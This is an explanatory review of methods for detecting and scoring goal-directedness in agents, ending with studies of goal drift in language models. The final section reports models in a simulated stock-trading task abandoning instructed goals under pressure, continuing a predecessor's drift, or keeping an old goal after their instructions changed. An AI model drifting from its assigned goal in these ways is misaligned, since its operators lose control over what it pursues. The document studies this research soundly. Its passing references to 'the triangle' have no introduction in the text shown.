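In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method is based only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly will block the water as well as any agent could. They propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

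In the main example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It reaches the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse reaches its chosen side only 25% of the time, the chance becomes 0.30 for choosing right and 0.70 for choosing left, so a mouse that wants cheese will learn to choose left.

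The experimenter can test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake by giving it cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

This test can find several goals in one system. In a common design for learning programs, an "actor" chooses the action that a "critic" rates highest, while the critic is trained to predict the reward accurately. Kenton and colleagues' method identifies them as two agents with different objectives. If the experimenter leaves out the variables that separate them, the method identifies the same system as one agent whose objective is reward.

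A change of goal is harder for the method to handle. Suppose the mouse becomes thirsty on the day the experimenter changes the ice, and there is water on the left. The mouse switches to the left, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the ice was the reason. Kenton and colleagues' proof rules out unmotivated switches by assuming that agents always choose the best policy for their objectives and break ties the same way every time. In practice, the experimenter could restore the original ice and check whether the mouse goes right again. If it doesn't, the experimenter should add thirst to the model as another variable and vary it separately. The goal would also have to last for many trials, because one trial isn't enough to show what policy the mouse is following.

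The same approach could help identify when a goal was reinterpreted. Suppose the experimenter tells a building crew that the site will never have electricity, so wiring the house won't provide heat or light. A crew that takes "finished" to mean walls and a roof has no reason to change its plans, but one that takes it to include heat and light will look for another source of power. Repeating the test each month would show when the crew's interpretation changed, but not whether the crew had corrected a mistake or replaced its goal.

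### How much better than chance?

Kenton and colleagues' test classifies a system as an agent or not. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give it a score instead. They suppose that a system has a certain utility function and predict its actions on that basis, assuming as little else as possible. For a single decision, the predicted probability of action a is proportional to

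e^(β × expected utility of a)

where β represents how reliably the system chooses well. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. The score uses whichever β predicts the system's behaviour best:

score = average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, so the second term is what we would get by guessing. If a mouse can go left or right and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, its score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 = 0.19. If it always goes toward the cheese, it scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. The scores add up over several decisions.

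A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The score therefore shows how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, but not whether it wants the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give a negative score to a system that does worse than chance.

Suppose a courier goes to village A on 50 days and village B on 50 days. Any fixed preference predicts the same probability of A every day. The best such prediction is 1/2, so the courier scores 0. If its goal may depend on the date, and the observer knows when it switches, the predictions are always right and the courier scores 0.69 per day. The next table compares a courier that switches once, after day 50, with one that tosses a coin every morning. It gives the score per day from a single 100-day record.

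| Goals the observer allows | Switches after day 50 | Tosses a coin every day |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed preference | 0 | About 0 |
| A preference that reverses after day 50 | 0.69 | About 0 |
| A separate preference for each day | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The coin-tosser's score of 0.69 is an error caused by fitting 100 preferences to 100 choices. By MacDermott and colleagues' definition, a policy that chooses completely at random scores 0 for every utility function. The observer could expose the error by recording another 100 days of choices, because the fitted preferences would correctly predict only about half of them.

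Another remedy is to penalize complicated goals, as Orseau and colleagues do. Describing the courier's single switch takes 7.6 bits, or 5.3 in natural-log units. The penalty is 0.05 per day, so this courier still scores 0.64. A separate preference for each day carries a penalty of 0.69 per day, which reduces the score to zero.

These remedies don't exclude a courier that follows the same arbitrary list of destinations in every 100-day round. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score if its goal can be about its own actions. They avoid this by measuring goal-directedness toward other variables, such as whether a parcel reaches the customer who ordered it. A courier that goes to A only when a customer there has ordered something then scores 0.69, even with a goal that doesn't change with the date. A courier that follows the arbitrary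 list scores about 0 unless the list happens to match the orders.

If a dispatcher tells the courier each morning where to go, the observer has to include the instruction among the variables the goal can refer to. The courier's goal is then "be where the dispatcher said", and it scores 0.69 instead of 0. The same approach would work for any goal variable the observer can identify and measure.

Composite objectives cause no special difficulty if they give every outcome a number, because the measure doesn't require a weighted sum. The measure works less well for a group that values fairness between its members. Suppose a crew can build a shed, a lodge or a cottage, and its clients have it toss a coin between the shed and the lodge because they think that is fairest. The crew scores ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41, but it would score ln 3 = 1.10 if it always built the lodge. Its score is above zero because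 it never builds the cottage, but the coin toss lowers the score just as random errors would, even though the clients chose it for fairness.

It may also favour a goal that is narrower than the real one. MacDermott and colleagues tested an agent that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the goal area from one square along each of two edges to four. The agent's goal-directedness score for its actual reward function fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because the larger goal was easier to reach by accident. But the score for the utility function that best explained its behaviour stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the area. An observer could therefore miss a reinterpretation that broadened the goal if the system kept reaching it in the same way.

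The score also depends on the situations a system encounters. Two readings of "finished" predict the same work until the walls and roof are up. To distinguish them, the observer would need to record what the crew does after that and include heat and light among the variables the goal can refer to.

### Is goal-directedness relative?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency depends on choices like these. They start from a definition by which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to what it observes. Each part of this definition requires a decision:

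- *Boundary*: when someone uses a stick to feel their way, we could count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- *Source of action*: Kenton and colleagues' method can find an agent with one choice of variables and none with another.
- *Goal*: we could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° wants it to be 20°, so we need a principle for deciding which goals count.
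- *Adaptation*: a fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, but we might not call that adapting, because the policy itself never changes.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these four choices a *reference frame*. They conclude that a system has agency only relative to a frame, and that the choice of frame is arbitrary.

The formal measures support the claim that the result depends on the frame. The triangle looks like a device or an agent depending on whether its goal may switch, and the courier scores 0 or 0.69 depending on which variables its goal may refer to. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat on its own isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but that the thermostat together with its designers is one, because the designers would have built it differently.

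However, the choice of frame need not be arbitrary, because some frames lead to better predictions than others. The frame that allowed the triangle to switch goals predicted its path far better than the alternatives, even with a penalty for the switch. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible way to choose a frame, but they leave open which principles for choosing are defensible.

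Their argument also has a gap. A system is an agent only if it has all four properties in the same frame. Even if each property depends on the frame, a rock might never have all four in the same frame, and it would then not be an agent in any frame. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet given a formal proof or a precise definition of a frame. Their argument is a good reason to report the frame with every measurement, but not to accept their stronger claim that every system's agency is relative.

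For a system with changing goals, the frame should include the period of observation and the kinds of change the observer allows. Two observers may agree about everything the courier does and still give it scores of 0 and 0.69.

### Goal drift in language models

MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would tell us little, since the text is its action. Other researchers have given models a goal and a task with measurable results to see whether the models stick to the goal.

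Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. They instructed each model either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news stories then pressured the model to pursue the other goal, without directly telling it to switch. The drift score is the share of the budget that a model invests according to its instructions without this pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

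When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to reduce emissions. Drift was much lower when the instructions also told the model to ignore the other goal. These scores measure how far a model departs from its instructions but don't show what replaced them. Suppose a model scores 0.5 when it would otherwise follow its instructions perfectly. It might split its money evenly in every quarter, which would suggest a mixture of goals. It might follow one goal for the first half of the simulation and the other for the second, which would suggest a changed goal. Or it might choose at random each quarter, which would be noise.

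Arike and colleagues also told the models to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested new money against its instructions in 240 runs, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. When the researchers added pressure and asked the models at the end what their goal was, some described a hybrid of the two. GPT-4o mini stated a goal that departed from its instructions in most runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

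Some of this drift may have been habit. When Arike and colleagues replaced the models' earlier actions with meaningless sentences, the models tended to do worse afterwards, as if copying the pattern. Filler text of the same length had much less effect. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Kenton and colleagues' approach suggests testing this further by making the polluting companies unprofitable. A model that had adopted profit as a goal should then sell their shares, whereas one that was repeating its earlier actions would keep buying them.

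*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

In a harder version, GPT-4o mini was supposed to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then pursue profit, and the newer models took over from it 10 steps after the switch. Most of them recognized that the goal was now profit and invested new money for profit, but failed to sell the environmental stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift. It seems closer to pursuing the right goal incompletely than to changing goals, although the portfolio looks as if it serves a mixture of the two.

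Reinterpretation may also explain some of the drift. After a takeover, GPT-5-mini followed its goal perfectly and consistently when the instructions said that the budget included stocks it already held, but not when they left this out. Menon and colleagues suggest that models may be uncertain about what an ambiguous goal means, or may interpret it in a way that suits their existing preferences.

In the clearest test of a changed goal, the researchers edited models' instructions after 15 steps, changing the goal from profit to emissions. Over the next 10 steps, models almost always pursued only one of the two goals. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. The version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. These results may depend on the task, since most models recovered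 from inherited drift much better when ranking patients in a simulated emergency room than when trading stocks.

Both studies concern goals that a model receives in its instructions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked instead for preferences that models already have. They asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, over a range of pairs, and fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness in the answers. The function fit larger models better, which suggests that their preferences are more coherent. The fit measures consistency across questions, not change over time. If a model answered from two different sets of values depending on something the researchers didn't record, the difference would show up as noise when they fitted a single utility function.

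Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured noise directly by running models repeatedly on the same tasks. They divided the errors into *bias*, which is the same in every run, and *variance*, which differs between runs, and defined *incoherence* as the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a courier should always go to A, and we count A as 0 and B as 1. If it goes to B in every run, the error is all bias. If it goes to B in 10% of runs, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so incoherence is 90%. Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting, while the effect of model size varied between experiments.

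A system can vary between runs and still have a goal within each one. For example, a model might settle on one of two goals at random at the start and then pursue it perfectly to the end. Its errors would look partly incoherent, although every run was strongly goal-directed. To detect this, researchers would have to check whether the choices within each run are consistent with each other, as Menon and colleagues did when they looked for hybrids.
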